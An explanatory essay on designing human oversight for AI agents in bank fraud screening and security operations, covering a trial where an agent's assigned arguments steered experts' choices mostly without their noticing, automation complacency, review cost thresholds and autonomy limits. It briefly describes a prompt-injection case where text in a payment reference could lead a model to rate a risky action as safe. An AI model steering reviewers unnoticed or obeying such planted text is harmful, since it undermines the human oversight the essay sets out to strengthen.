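Many decisions that reach a reviewer are less clear-cut than whether to approve a dangerous command, and in these an agent can determine the outcome without anyone making an error. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) introduces a randomised trial of such decisions. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes how 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end an advisory programme for farms.

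In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each participant made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. One choice was between measuring crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar of operating cost. Another was whether to count all farms equally or give more weight to those that produce more. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the participants did not know about the coin flip.

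Participants in the trial chose the option the agent recommended 86% of the time. A coin toss determined the recommendation, so they would have matched it about half the time if they had ignored the agent. The merits of the options cannot explain the difference, so the trial is strong evidence that the agent influenced their decisions.

A participant who followed the agent on all four choices could still have produced a sound analysis, because no option was incorrect. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. That comparison does not come from the coin flips, but it suggests that an agent can improve people's work while also determining its direction.

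The agent had a less clear effect on the final recommendation. Its preference between expanding and ending the programme shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If this result holds up, a reviewer can reject an agent's conclusion and still be influenced by how the agent framed the earlier steps.

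When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Many participants probably had no opinion yet. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched.

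The trial may overstate how much an ordinary agent influences people, because the researchers told this one to argue for a side. It also used a single task with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. But in a separate check, an agent with no assigned preference still settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. If a bank's reviewers all use the same agent, it could push all their decisions in the same direction.

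Security work has many decisions of this kind, such as whether an incident is major under DORA or material to investors. When an agent proposes the classification and a manager confirms it, the manager's agreement may add little independent judgment. According to KIberblick, the researchers suggest that the agent could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving its own.

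The trial also makes a reviewer's written reasons weaker proof of a meaningful review, because the reviewer may only be restating the agent's arguments. A bank that relies on those reasons could mistake them for an independent opinion. Records of what the reviewer did are harder to produce by simply agreeing with the agent, especially if they show that the reviewer consulted documents the agent had not cited.

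## Automation complacency and its effect on the thresholds

Review is less valuable the more fraud reviewers miss, so the bank's thresholds have to reflect how often they miss it. Much of the research on why people miss things comes from aviation, where pilots supervise automatic systems while also flying the aircraft.

### How attention moves away

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attribute complacency mainly to competition for attention when a person handles manual and automated tasks at once. A neglected manual task soon goes wrong, while the automated one usually keeps working, so the person checks the automated one less often. Each time they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, they have a little more reason to skip the next one.

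To review one payment, a reviewer reads the payment history, looks up the receiving account, phones the customer and reads the agent's assessment. If the agent's assessments have been right for weeks and 30 cases are waiting, the phone call is the easiest step to skip.

### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first measurements of how complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges and corrected faults.

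*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment, which had 24 participants. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation failed to correct one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. In one group the automation's reliability was constant, and it corrected 14 of the 16 faults for half the group and nine for the other half. In the other group it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. All participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed.

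The two groups started at about the same level. People whose automation varied soon caught more than 80% of its failures. Those with constant automation caught far fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in every block after the first. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the varied group.

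In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to supervise, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency therefore arose only when people had competing work and the automation's reliability was constant.

Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference to the share of failures people caught, even though those with the worse system had to step in seven times per block instead of twice. Each level had only a handful of people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter, reasoning that people form an opinion of a device early and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way. A security agent that makes errors at the same low rate for months gives its reviewers little reason to revise their opinion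 of it.

### A fault or a sensible use of attention

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray and others have objected to the word "complacency". Someone with three tasks should look least often at the one that needs them least, and will then miss an occasional failure even if they divide their attention perfectly. On this view, a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person also looked less often than the machine's reliability justified.

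The 1993 experiment is partly open to this objection, because the experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. But both groups heard the same instructions, and the group whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures without doing worse at the other two tasks. The group with constant reliability gained no measurable benefit from paying less attention. People supervising the less reliable system also had good reason to watch it more closely, but their results show no sign that they did.

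A missed fraud costs the bank the same on either view, but the remedies differ. If reviewers are dividing their time sensibly among too many cases, telling them to be more careful will achieve little, and the bank has to send them fewer cases or give them more time for each.

### When harmful cases are rare

People also miss things more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In a simulated office job where people handled 300 emails, attacks were also more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 5% or 20%.

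*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students sorting images of blood cells missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones when one cell in ten was cancerous, although they knew the proportion. The miss rate rose as the researchers increased the number of votes from one to seven, because when each person is more likely than not to miss a cell, a majority is even more likely to miss it. A bank that lets three reviewers vote on a payment could have the same problem. Holding the payment if any one of them objects would catch more fraud, but would also stop more genuine payments.

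Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can recover much of the loss. In a second experiment by Epping and colleagues, on a platform where people label medical images for prizes, a fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine probabilities, corrected for each person's bias and then for the group's, missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%. Nine reviews of one payment would cost €45, so a bank could justify them only for large payments.

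Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suggest that many of these misses happen because people see the target but answer "no" out of habit. Their participants looked for a tool among other objects. As the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 2%, misses rose from 10% to 31%. But among participants who could press a key to take back their previous answer, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, and that rise was not statistically significant.

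That explanation fits decisions that take two or three seconds, such as approving a routine command. A short delay before the command runs would let people cancel an accidental approval. The explanation fits a six-minute payment review less well. Fleck and Mitroff themselves note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and that in a study by Gur and colleagues, radiologists' accuracy did not depend significantly on how common disease was.

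Other remedies have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, but they also increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off among 290 people on the labelling platform. People missed fewer cancerous cells in their real work, but raised more false alarms, when half of the images with feedback were cancerous instead of a fifth. Planting test cases in a reviewer's queue could have a similar effect.

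When clear targets become scarce, people usually miss more of them, but they can also start to count borderline cases as targets. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compares these two effects. Feedback may determine which one occurs. A bank therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will err towards releasing payments.

### Frequent false alarms

A value limit can cause alert fatigue by filling the queue with genuine payments. Suppose a bank sends every flagged payment above €5,000 to a person, and one in 1,000 of them is fraudulent. A reviewer who decides 70 a day sees a fraud about once every 14 working days, and comes to expect referred payments to be genuine. The reviewer may also learn that the agent is nearly always right when it calls a payment genuine. Both expectations make the reviewer more likely to release the next payment.

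### Whether filtering helps the reviewer

If reviewers miss fraud because it is rare, they should miss less of it when an agent raises the proportion of fraud in their queue. In the calibration check, 4% of the 10,000 payments were fraudulent. With corrected probabilities, the bank sends 700 of the payments to reviewers, and 25% of those are fraudulent.

How rare threats are among the cases a person reviews depends on which cases the agent removes. Claude Code's automated check blocks most dangerous commands, so a person who reviewed only the commands that passed would find dangerous ones much less often than before. The bank's agent blocks only 50 payments and releases 9,250, most of them genuine, so it mainly removes genuine payments from review.

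Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) ran a fairly direct test in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They took the screening mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Radiologists had already read these images in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Three other radiologists then read them as a single list, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it.

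| Reading | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| List with 50% cancers, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| List with 50% cancers, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The radiologists found more cancers in the enriched list, but they also wrongly recalled 33% of the healthy women instead of 2%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became readier to suspect it. Those reading the enriched list also had no earlier images or medical histories to consult, and their decisions affected no patients, which may have contributed. The result suggests that filtering makes people more suspicious, but not necessarily better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

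The AI alone flagged 69% of cancers and cleared 96% of healthy women, and its advice moved the radiologists' results towards those rates. With the advice, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had previously missed. The session with AI always came second, so practice may explain some of the change.

Screening programmes have had better results with filtering. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which combines earlier studies, found that AI triage left cancer detection about the same and cut recalls by 11%. Detection held steady partly because each study had set its triage threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity. But the fall in recalls suggests that a filter need not produce many false alarms.

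Even a queue with a higher share of harmful cases may contain very few of a particular kind. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a new type of scam might appear only once a month in a payment queue with 25% fraud, and reviewers could miss most examples of it while their overall catch rate looked good.

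### Harder cases and lost practice

Filtering also makes the queue harder. The agent releases payments that are clearly genuine and blocks those that are clearly fraudulent, so reviewers get the ones with conflicting evidence. A reviewer who could catch 90% of all frauds may catch a much smaller share of these.

People may also rely on the agent most in these cases. In the mammogram study, readers in the two reading positions dropped 30% and 48% of their mildest suspicions in the session with AI, but hardly any of their stronger ones. Of the mildest suspicions they dropped, 39% and 30% turned out to be cancer.

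*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how such failures affect a whole system, using errors in US food assistance payments. The model combines AI flags with ordinary review of unflagged cases. When the AI detected 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 25 jurisdictions could still reach their target. When staff instead corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 24 jurisdictions could. Staff failures did more damage because flagged cases get no ordinary review afterwards, whereas ordinary review may still catch errors the AI misses. At the bank, a payment that a reviewer releases gets no further check either.

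Reviewers may also lose skill if they see only the cases an agent selects and read its summary first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres as they examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

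The fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or season might explain the fall. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* quotes the researchers' conclusion that AI may have had a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour". This could mean either that the doctors had become less able or that they were making less effort. Elsewhere, detection without AI did not decline after doctors began using it.

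Short breaks from a task seem harmless. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people handed one of three flight tasks to the automation for ten minutes and then took it back. They did this four times, with no lasting loss of performance. Fraud reviewers may rely on an agent for years, and there is little evidence about the effects of relying on automation for that long. Having reviewers investigate some payments from the original records, without the agent's summary, would be a low-effort precaution in case the agent fails.

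### The review range for a reviewer who misses fraud

The catch rate, h, is the share of fraudulent payments put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Suppose that the reviewer never stops a genuine payment. Reviewing a payment of A euros then costs €5 plus the average loss from frauds that the reviewer misses:

5 + (1 − h)pA

Releasing the payment costs pA, so a review is cheaper when p > 5/(hA). Blocking costs 20(1 − p), so a review is cheaper when p < 15/(20 + (1 − h)A). With h = 1, these limits are 5% and 75% for a €100 payment.

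As h falls, the lower limit rises and the upper limit falls until they meet. A review saves most at the value of p where releasing and blocking cost the same, which is 20/(A + 20). Either option costs 20A/(A + 20) there. The reviewer saves a share h of that amount, and this saving has to exceed the €5 price of the review. Rearranging gives

h > 0.25 + 5/A.

For a €100 payment, a review can be the cheapest option only if h exceeds 30%, whatever the agent's confidence. The minimum is 50% for a €20 payment and approaches 25% as payments get larger.

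The 25% minimum is the €5 cost of a review divided by the €20 cost of stopping a genuine payment. If wrongly stopping a €400,000 house purchase costs €2,000, the minimum falls to about 0.25%, so even a poor reviewer is worth having for such payments.

| Catch rate, €100 payment | Review is cheapest when p is between |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 5% and 75% |
| 80% | 6.25% and 37.5% |
| 54% | 9% and 23% |
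| 13.6% | No value of p |

If a reviewer's detection rate is 13.6%, a review is cheaper than releasing the payment only when p is above 37%, and cheaper than blocking it only when p is below 14%. No value of p meets both conditions, so the agent should decide alone, releasing payments when p is below 1/6 and blocking them when it is above. A review would be worthwhile only if it cost less than €2.27.

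The 13.6% catch rate comes from Anthropic's testers, and the 54% rate comes from Microsoft's analysts when the agent had wrongly called an email harmless. Neither group was reviewing payments, so a bank should not use either figure as its own catch rate.

### What the correction does to the bank's decisions

For the 10,000 payments of €100 in the calibration check, with corrected probabilities, the total cost of fraud, wrongly stopped payments and reviews would be:

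| Catch rate | Payments sent to reviewers | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 700 | €22,160 |
| 80%, thresholds unchanged | 700 | €25,680 |
| 80%, thresholds corrected | 500 | €24,800 |
| 13.6%, thresholds unchanged | 700 | €37,366 |
| 13.6%, no reviews | 0 | €26,820 |

If reviewers caught only 13.6% of frauds and the bank kept its old thresholds, it would pay €10,546 more than if it had no reviewers. The agent would pass them payments it should have blocked, and they would release most of the frauds.

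At a catch rate of 80%, correcting the thresholds saves €880, but the agent then blocks 250 payments by itself instead of 50. The number of genuine payments it blocks rises from eight to 111. In the EU, Article 22 may require a person's involvement in some of those refusals, even when automatic blocking costs less.

Mistakes by reviewers matter more for larger payments, because each missed fraud costs the whole amount. The upper limit stays at 75% for every amount with a perfect reviewer, but with a catch rate of 80% it falls to 3.9% for a payment of €1,800 and 1.5% for one of €5,000. The €1,800 transfer with a 6% probability of fraud is then no longer worth reviewing, because a review costs €26.60 on average, counting missed frauds, while blocking costs €18.80. That result depends heavily on the €20 assumed for stopping a genuine payment. If the real cost is €50, blocking costs €47 and the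 transfer should go to a reviewer again.

Real reviewers also stop some genuine payments. If f is the share of genuine payments they stop, the condition becomes h − f > 0.25 + 5/A, so the false-alarm rate is subtracted from the catch rate. For example, when the radiologists read the enriched list without AI, they found 81% of cancers and wrongly recalled 33% of healthy women, a difference of 48 points. In ordinary screening the difference was about 60 points, even though the detection rate was lower. A payment reviewer with the enriched-list figures would be worth using on a €100 payment only when p was between about 13% and 26%.

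Correcting the thresholds may also change the catch rate. With a catch rate of 80%, the correction removes the most suspicious payments from the review queue, and the share of frauds in the queue falls from 25% to 16%. If reviewers miss a larger share of frauds when fraud is rarer, their catch rate could drop below the 80% used to set the new thresholds, so the bank has to measure it again after the change.

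## Combining the tests and matching them to reviewers' capacity

The tests described so far can give conflicting answers about the same case. Suppose the bank's agent is 99% sure that an account is collecting stolen money. Expected cost favours closing the account at once, but the law may require a person to decide. An escalation policy therefore has to apply the tests in a fixed order:

1. Legal duty: if the law requires a person to make a decision, the agent may not make it alone.
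2. Hard value limit: a person decides on every flagged payment above the limit.
3. Reversibility and urgency: if the harm would grow while the case waits, the agent takes a step that a person can undo, then asks for a review.
4. Expected cost: the agent chooses the cheapest of the actions still open to it, including a review.

The legal and value tests come first because neither depends on p. Each rules out some actions and leaves others open. An agent that is not allowed to close an account can still stop payments from it, and an agent that is not allowed to decide on a €9,000 transfer can still hold it. If the agent compared costs before checking the value limit, it could release a large payment because p was far too low, which the limit is meant to prevent.

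Urgency comes before expected cost because the cost comparison assumes that a case gets no worse while it waits. That is roughly true of a payment the bank is holding, but not of a computer whose files an attacker is encrypting.

The check for unfamiliar cases should come just before the cost comparison, since p is unreliable for a case unlike any in the calibration data. Referring suspected crimes to the money-laundering officer remains a separate process.

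### The danger of a single weighted score

Some designs instead combine the tests into one score. Suppose a bank scores each case from 0 to 1 for doubt, value and legal duty, multiplies the scores by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and sends the case to a person if the total reaches 0.4. Doubt is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls linearly to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

Closing an account with almost no money in it scores 0.2 for the legal duty and nothing for value. If p is 0.7, doubt adds 0.3, the total is 0.5, and a person decides. If p is 0.99, doubt adds only 0.01, the total is 0.21, and the agent closes the account alone. The legal duty is the same in both cases, but the agent's high confidence overrides it in the second.

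Raising the legal weight to 0.4 would solve this, because the legal duty alone would then reach the threshold. But the duty would in effect be a separate rule hidden inside a sum, and that rule would stop working if somebody later raised the threshold to 0.45.

Ordinary code should apply the legal and value tests. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends fixed rules for deciding how much approval an action needs. A language model that reads the untrusted material in a request could be manipulated into rating a dangerous action as low-risk. For example, a criminal could write "pre-approved by compliance" in a payment's reference field, but that text cannot affect a rule that reads only the amount.

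### Five cases

The table applies the four tests to five cases, with a value limit of €5,000 and a review price of €5.

| Case | p | Test that decides | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €40 payment | 0.02 | Expected cost | Releases it |
| €9,000 payment | 0.01 | Value limit | Holds it for a reviewer |
| €100 payment | 0.90 | Expected cost | Blocks it |
| Closing a customer's account | 0.99 | Legal duty | Stops outgoing payments and asks a person to decide |
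| Laptop in an active ransomware attack | 0.95 | Reversibility and urgency | Isolates it, then asks for a review |

Releasing the €40 payment costs 80 cents on average, much less than a review. Blocking the €100 payment costs €2 on average, because only one such payment in ten is genuine. The customer should still be able to ask a person to reconsider the block.

The €9,000 payment shows why the value limit should not depend on the cost comparison. If reviewers catch every fraud, both tests send the payment to a person, because a review costs €5, while blocking costs €19.80 on average and releasing costs €90. But if reviewers catch only 80% of frauds, a review costs €23 on average, so the cost comparison favours blocking, and the agent would refuse a payment that is 99% likely to be genuine. This happens because the comparison assumes that stopping any genuine payment costs €20, which is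 probably too low for one of this size. The value limit sends the payment to a person even if nobody has corrected that figure.

### Acting before asking

Isolating a laptop stops its user from working whether or not the attack is real, while waiting does harm only if it is real. Let R be the loss from isolating the laptop until a person reviews the decision, W the extra damage a real attack would do in that time, and p the probability that the attack is real. Isolating first has the lower expected loss when pW > R, or p > R/W.

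Suppose a reviewer needs an hour to reach the case, an hour without the laptop costs €50, and letting the ransomware run for an extra hour costs €50,000. The agent should then isolate the laptop before the review if p exceeds 0.1%. For a card-payment server that costs €20,000 per hour offline, the agent should do so only if p exceeds 40%.

Security specialists disagree about whether isolating a computer counts as reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a SOC agent with three tiers of authority. The agent may read data freely, take reversible steps such as quarantining a mailbox once a second agent has checked its reasoning, and take irreversible steps only with a person's approval. The paper classes disconnecting a computer as irreversible, whereas Microsoft's product, described below, disconnects computers automatically. The paper does not test its tiers,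 and elsewhere it requires a person's approval for every change to the network.

An organisation can resolve part of the disagreement by classifying the action and the machine together. Isolating a laptop is close to reversible because reconnecting it takes seconds, but nobody can recover the payments that fail while a card-payment server is isolated. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also have the agent write instructions for undoing each step when it proposes the step, which would show early if a step cannot be undone.

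Their system took a median of 6.3 seconds to show the analyst a recommendation after the first warning. That figure excludes the time the analyst takes to decide, which may be most of the delay at night.

### Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft Defender is a security product that monitors computers, user accounts and email. Its automatic attack disruption combines signals from these sources into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and contains them without human approval. Microsoft added automatic isolation of computers in May 2026 as a preview for early testing.

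Microsoft describes how this worked at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. A user had opened a malicious file, and two detectors raised alarms. Defender finished isolating the computer 128 seconds after the first detection, having spent 102 of those seconds combining the evidence and choosing a response. An analyst then took over, with the computer already offline and a record of what Defender had done. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and nobody can know how far the attack would have gone if Defender had waited for an analyst.

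Defender acts only at a stated confidence of 99% or more. Microsoft defines this confidence as the precision of its detectors, which is the share of their detections that prove to be real attacks. It is not the share of attacks that Defender catches, or the value of p for a particular computer. For example, if a detector fires 1,000 times, and 950 of those detections are certain to be attacks while the other 50 are attacks only 80% of the time, its precision is 99%. Each of those 50 still has a one in five chance of being a mistake. Microsoft also decides which detections were correct, partly with its own machine-learning models, and an individual customer's results may differ from the overall figure.

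A 99% requirement is much stricter than the 0.1% threshold for the laptop. Microsoft has reason to be strict because it acts for many organisations and does not know what an outage costs each of them. But an organisation that relies on Defender alone leaves many cases waiting for a person when isolating first would be cheaper.

Microsoft tests each new detector in audit mode, which normally means the detector records what it would have done without doing it. If a detector passes, Microsoft releases it in stages and continues to monitor it. A bank could test its own agent the same way, by having it record proposed isolations for a month while analysts work as usual, and then counting how many were right.

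Customers can undo every automatic action, and isolation ends by itself after a limited time. The time limit protects a wrongly isolated user if nobody reviews the case. But it also reconnects a compromised computer that nobody has cleaned, so someone has to review the case before the limit expires.

Customers can also exclude user accounts, groups of devices and network addresses, as Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains. For a group of devices, they can choose fully automatic action, one of several levels of approval, or no automatic response. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. An organisation that excludes its card-payment server should therefore arrange for someone to be woken whenever the agent would have isolated it.

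Automatic action can also confuse the people who have to take over. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes how, in spring 2025, a user typed a password into a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts did not realise that Defender had done this. They thought the attacker had spread through the network, so they called in the security leadership. An agent that acts first should immediately tell the analysts what it did, to which machines and why.

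*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) warns that attackers can deliberately provoke automatic containment to lock out legitimate users. One safeguard is a cumulative limit like the one for payments. For example, without a person's approval, the agent might disable at most five accounts an hour and none of the accounts administrators need to restore the others. A real attack could involve more than five accounts, so reaching the limit should page someone immediately.

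When CSO Online asked about this risk, Microsoft said customers should keep the feature on and adjust it for particular devices and users, because significant damage can occur in even a few extra minutes.

### Recording the agent's authority

An organisation also needs a record of what its agents may do, or it will have to work that out from software settings and staff memories. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, security specialist Zeltser (2026) proposes recording this in one table with a row for each security workflow. He cites a survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security work under strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

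The matrix gives each kind of action its own level of autonomy. In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser describes five levels:

| Level | Who does what |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | A person does all the work |
| Advisory | The AI recommends and a person acts |
| Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves |
| Conditional | The AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions |
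| Independent | The AI acts and a person audits it afterwards |

Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because the AI starts to act without a person approving each action. The bank's thresholds define the limits at the Conditional level. The matrix records those limits but doesn't include a method for calculating them, so it complements the four tests instead of replacing them.

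Two invented rows, set out here as columns, show what the bank might record:

| | Payment screening | Computer isolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Hold payments: Independent. Release or refuse up to €5,000: Conditional. Close accounts: Supervised. | Isolate laptops: Conditional. Isolate servers: Supervised. Delete files: Manual. |
| Accountable person | Head of fraud | SOC manager |
| Gate, where a person approves or reverses | Reviewer decides larger payments and all closures | Analyst confirms or lifts each isolation within an hour |
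| Residual risk and safeguard | Many small frauds, limited by a total per payee | Mass lockout, limited to five laptops an hour |
| What reopens the decision | New model, rising fraud rate, or 1 June 2027 | New model, two wrong isolations in a quarter, or 1 June 2027 |

A grant of authority needs an expiry date because it would otherwise last until something goes wrong. It also needs review when the model changes, since the agent earned its autonomy with the old model. Zeltser suggests withdrawing autonomy from an email agent after it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. A fixed count suits rare actions, but a busy agent needs a limit on its error rate. An agent that removes 10,000 messages a quarter would reach two mistakes even if 99.98% of its removals were right.

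Making an action reversible can justify more autonomy. In Zeltser's example, a person approves each permanent deletion of a phishing email, but the agent can move emails to a recoverable quarantine on its own.

The table does not stop an agent by itself, so Zeltser recommends enforcing each row through the permission settings of the agent's tools, with manual checks where those settings fall short.

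### When nobody answers

In the attack at 02:00 on a Saturday described earlier, the duty manager might sleep through the call. AWS recommends setting a time limit for each request, then trying a second reviewer or a manager, and finally falling back on a safe action, typically blocking the operation.

If nobody answers an agent's request, blocking it is a safe default when the action would delete data or send it outside the company. But blocking a request to stop an attack lets the attack continue. The policy should therefore set a default for each kind of request instead of always treating silence as a refusal.

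On that Saturday, the manager has to decide whether to take the customer-service system offline. The agent has already suspended the stolen login, so further damage depends on whether the intruder has another one. Suppose there is a 40% chance of that, an intruder would do €30,000 of damage an hour, and an outage costs €10,000 an hour. Leaving the system online then costs €12,000 an hour on average, €2,000 more than taking it offline. Waiting five minutes for the manager adds only about €170, and the manager may know something that changes the decision. If nobody answers, the agent should take the system offline.

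With the laptop, waiting costs almost €800 a minute, so the agent should not wait at all.

Time limits also have to reflect how fast attackers move. SANS cites 2023 figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that attackers took an average of 79 minutes to move beyond the first computer, and about seven minutes in the fastest cases. In a test by another company, Horizon3, an automated tool gained full privileges in about 60 seconds. Giving two managers ten minutes each, one after the other, would have been quick enough for the average attacker in 2023 but not for the fastest, and automated attacks leave even less time. Calling both managers at once cuts the maximum wait from 20 minutes to ten.

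Attacks also happen when few people are at work. Microsoft describes one on a medical research laboratory that was first visible at about 4 a.m. on a Friday in August 2023. Defender contained the compromised account before the attacker did any damage. Microsoft (2026) reports a later case in which an attacker tried to spread ransomware through the system that manages settings on all of a large educational institution's computers. Defender stopped the attack before the ransomware reached them. One change in such an attack can affect thousands of machines at once, so an hourly damage figure understates the harm from a short delay.

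If the law requires a person to decide whether to close an account, the agent cannot treat a reviewer's silence as approval by default. It can keep outgoing payments stopped in the meantime, but a stop that lasts weeks may harm the customer as much as closing the account would.

| Decision | Time for an answer | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate a laptop under attack | None | The agent isolates it and reports this |
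| Take the customer-service system offline | Five minutes, calling two managers at once | The agent takes it offline |
| Delete files that may be malicious | One day | The files stay in quarantine |
| Close an account | One business day, then the head of fraud | The account stays open with outgoing payments stopped |
| Release a €9,000 ordinary transfer | Until the legal deadline | The agent refuses it and offers a prompt review |
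| Release a €9,000 instant transfer | None | The agent refuses it and suggests an ordinary transfer |

The default for the €9,000 ordinary transfer is poor because releasing the payment would break the value limit, while refusing it without human review may breach the customer's rights if the effect is significant. Reviewers should therefore decide such payments before any that the agent could have settled alone.

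### When too many cases qualify

The bank's ten reviewers can read 700 cases a day. In the earlier calibration check, 700 of 10,000 payments were worth reviewing. If a busy day brought 20,000 flagged payments of €100 with the same mix of risks, 1,400 would be worth reviewing. If the agent sent all 1,400 to the reviewers, the queue would grow by 700 that day.

The bank can solve this by raising the price of a review in the agent's calculations. The €5 covers the reviewer's time, but when reviewers are fully occupied, reading one case also means not reading another. At €10, the review range for a €100 payment narrows from 0.05–0.75 to 0.10–0.50. On the busy day, 800 payments still fall within that range, so the price has to rise a little further.

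The next table ranks the 1,400 payments by the expected cost that a review avoids, before subtracting the €5 cost of the review. The avoided cost is the expected cost of releasing or blocking the payment, whichever is lower. Reviewers are still assumed to make no mistakes.

| Corrected probability of fraud | Payments | Cheaper action without a review | Cost avoided by each review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
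| 20% | 100 | Block | €16.00 |
| 14% | 300 | Release | €14.00 |
| 30% | 200 | Block | €14.00 |
| 40% | 200 | Block | €12.00 |
| 54% | 100 | Block | €9.20 |
| 9% | 400 | Release | €9.00 |
| 60% | 100 | Block | €8.00 |

Reviewers can read the 600 payments in the top three rows and half of the payments at 40%, so the price that matches the queue to their capacity is €12.

Ranking all the payments and reading the top 700 would give the same result, but only if the bank knew the whole day's payments in advance. The agent has to decide on each payment as it arrives, so a price is easier to use. The bank can set it each morning from the expected volume and adjust it every hour.

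The choice of ranking makes a considerable difference:

| Which 700 payments reviewers read | Saving per day, after paying for the reviews |
| --- | --- |
| Those with the highest expected saving | €6,300 |
| Those with the highest probability of fraud | €5,020 |
| A random half | €4,660 |

If reviewers take the most suspicious payments first, they don't reach the 300 with a 14% probability of fraud, even though reviewing one of those avoids more loss than reviewing one at 60%. Ranking by doubt, with the payments closest to 50% first, does no better here because it selects the same 700 payments.

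If the bank assumed that wrongly stopping any payment costs €20, no review could avoid more than €20 in costs, however large the payment. Reviewing the €9,000 payment with a p of 0.01 would then save €14.80. If wrongly stopping it really costs €2,000, the review saves €85 and the payment moves far up the ranking. The bank also has to use the reviewers' measured catch rate when it calculates the savings.

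The agent immediately settles the 700 payments left out of review by taking the cheaper action on each. It blocks 300, of which 146 are genuine, and releases 400, of which 36 are fraudulent. Those mistakes cost €6,520, while reviewing the payments would have cost €3,500, so the shortage of reviewers costs the bank €3,020 on a day like this. One more reviewer would read another 70 payments and save the bank €490 after their pay. If the price stays well above €5 for months, the bank should hire more reviewers.

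Many SOCs have no such rule for the cases they leave out. According to Microsoft, 42% of alerts go uninvestigated for lack of capacity. Leaving an alert unread has the same effect as closing it, except that nobody has weighed the risk.

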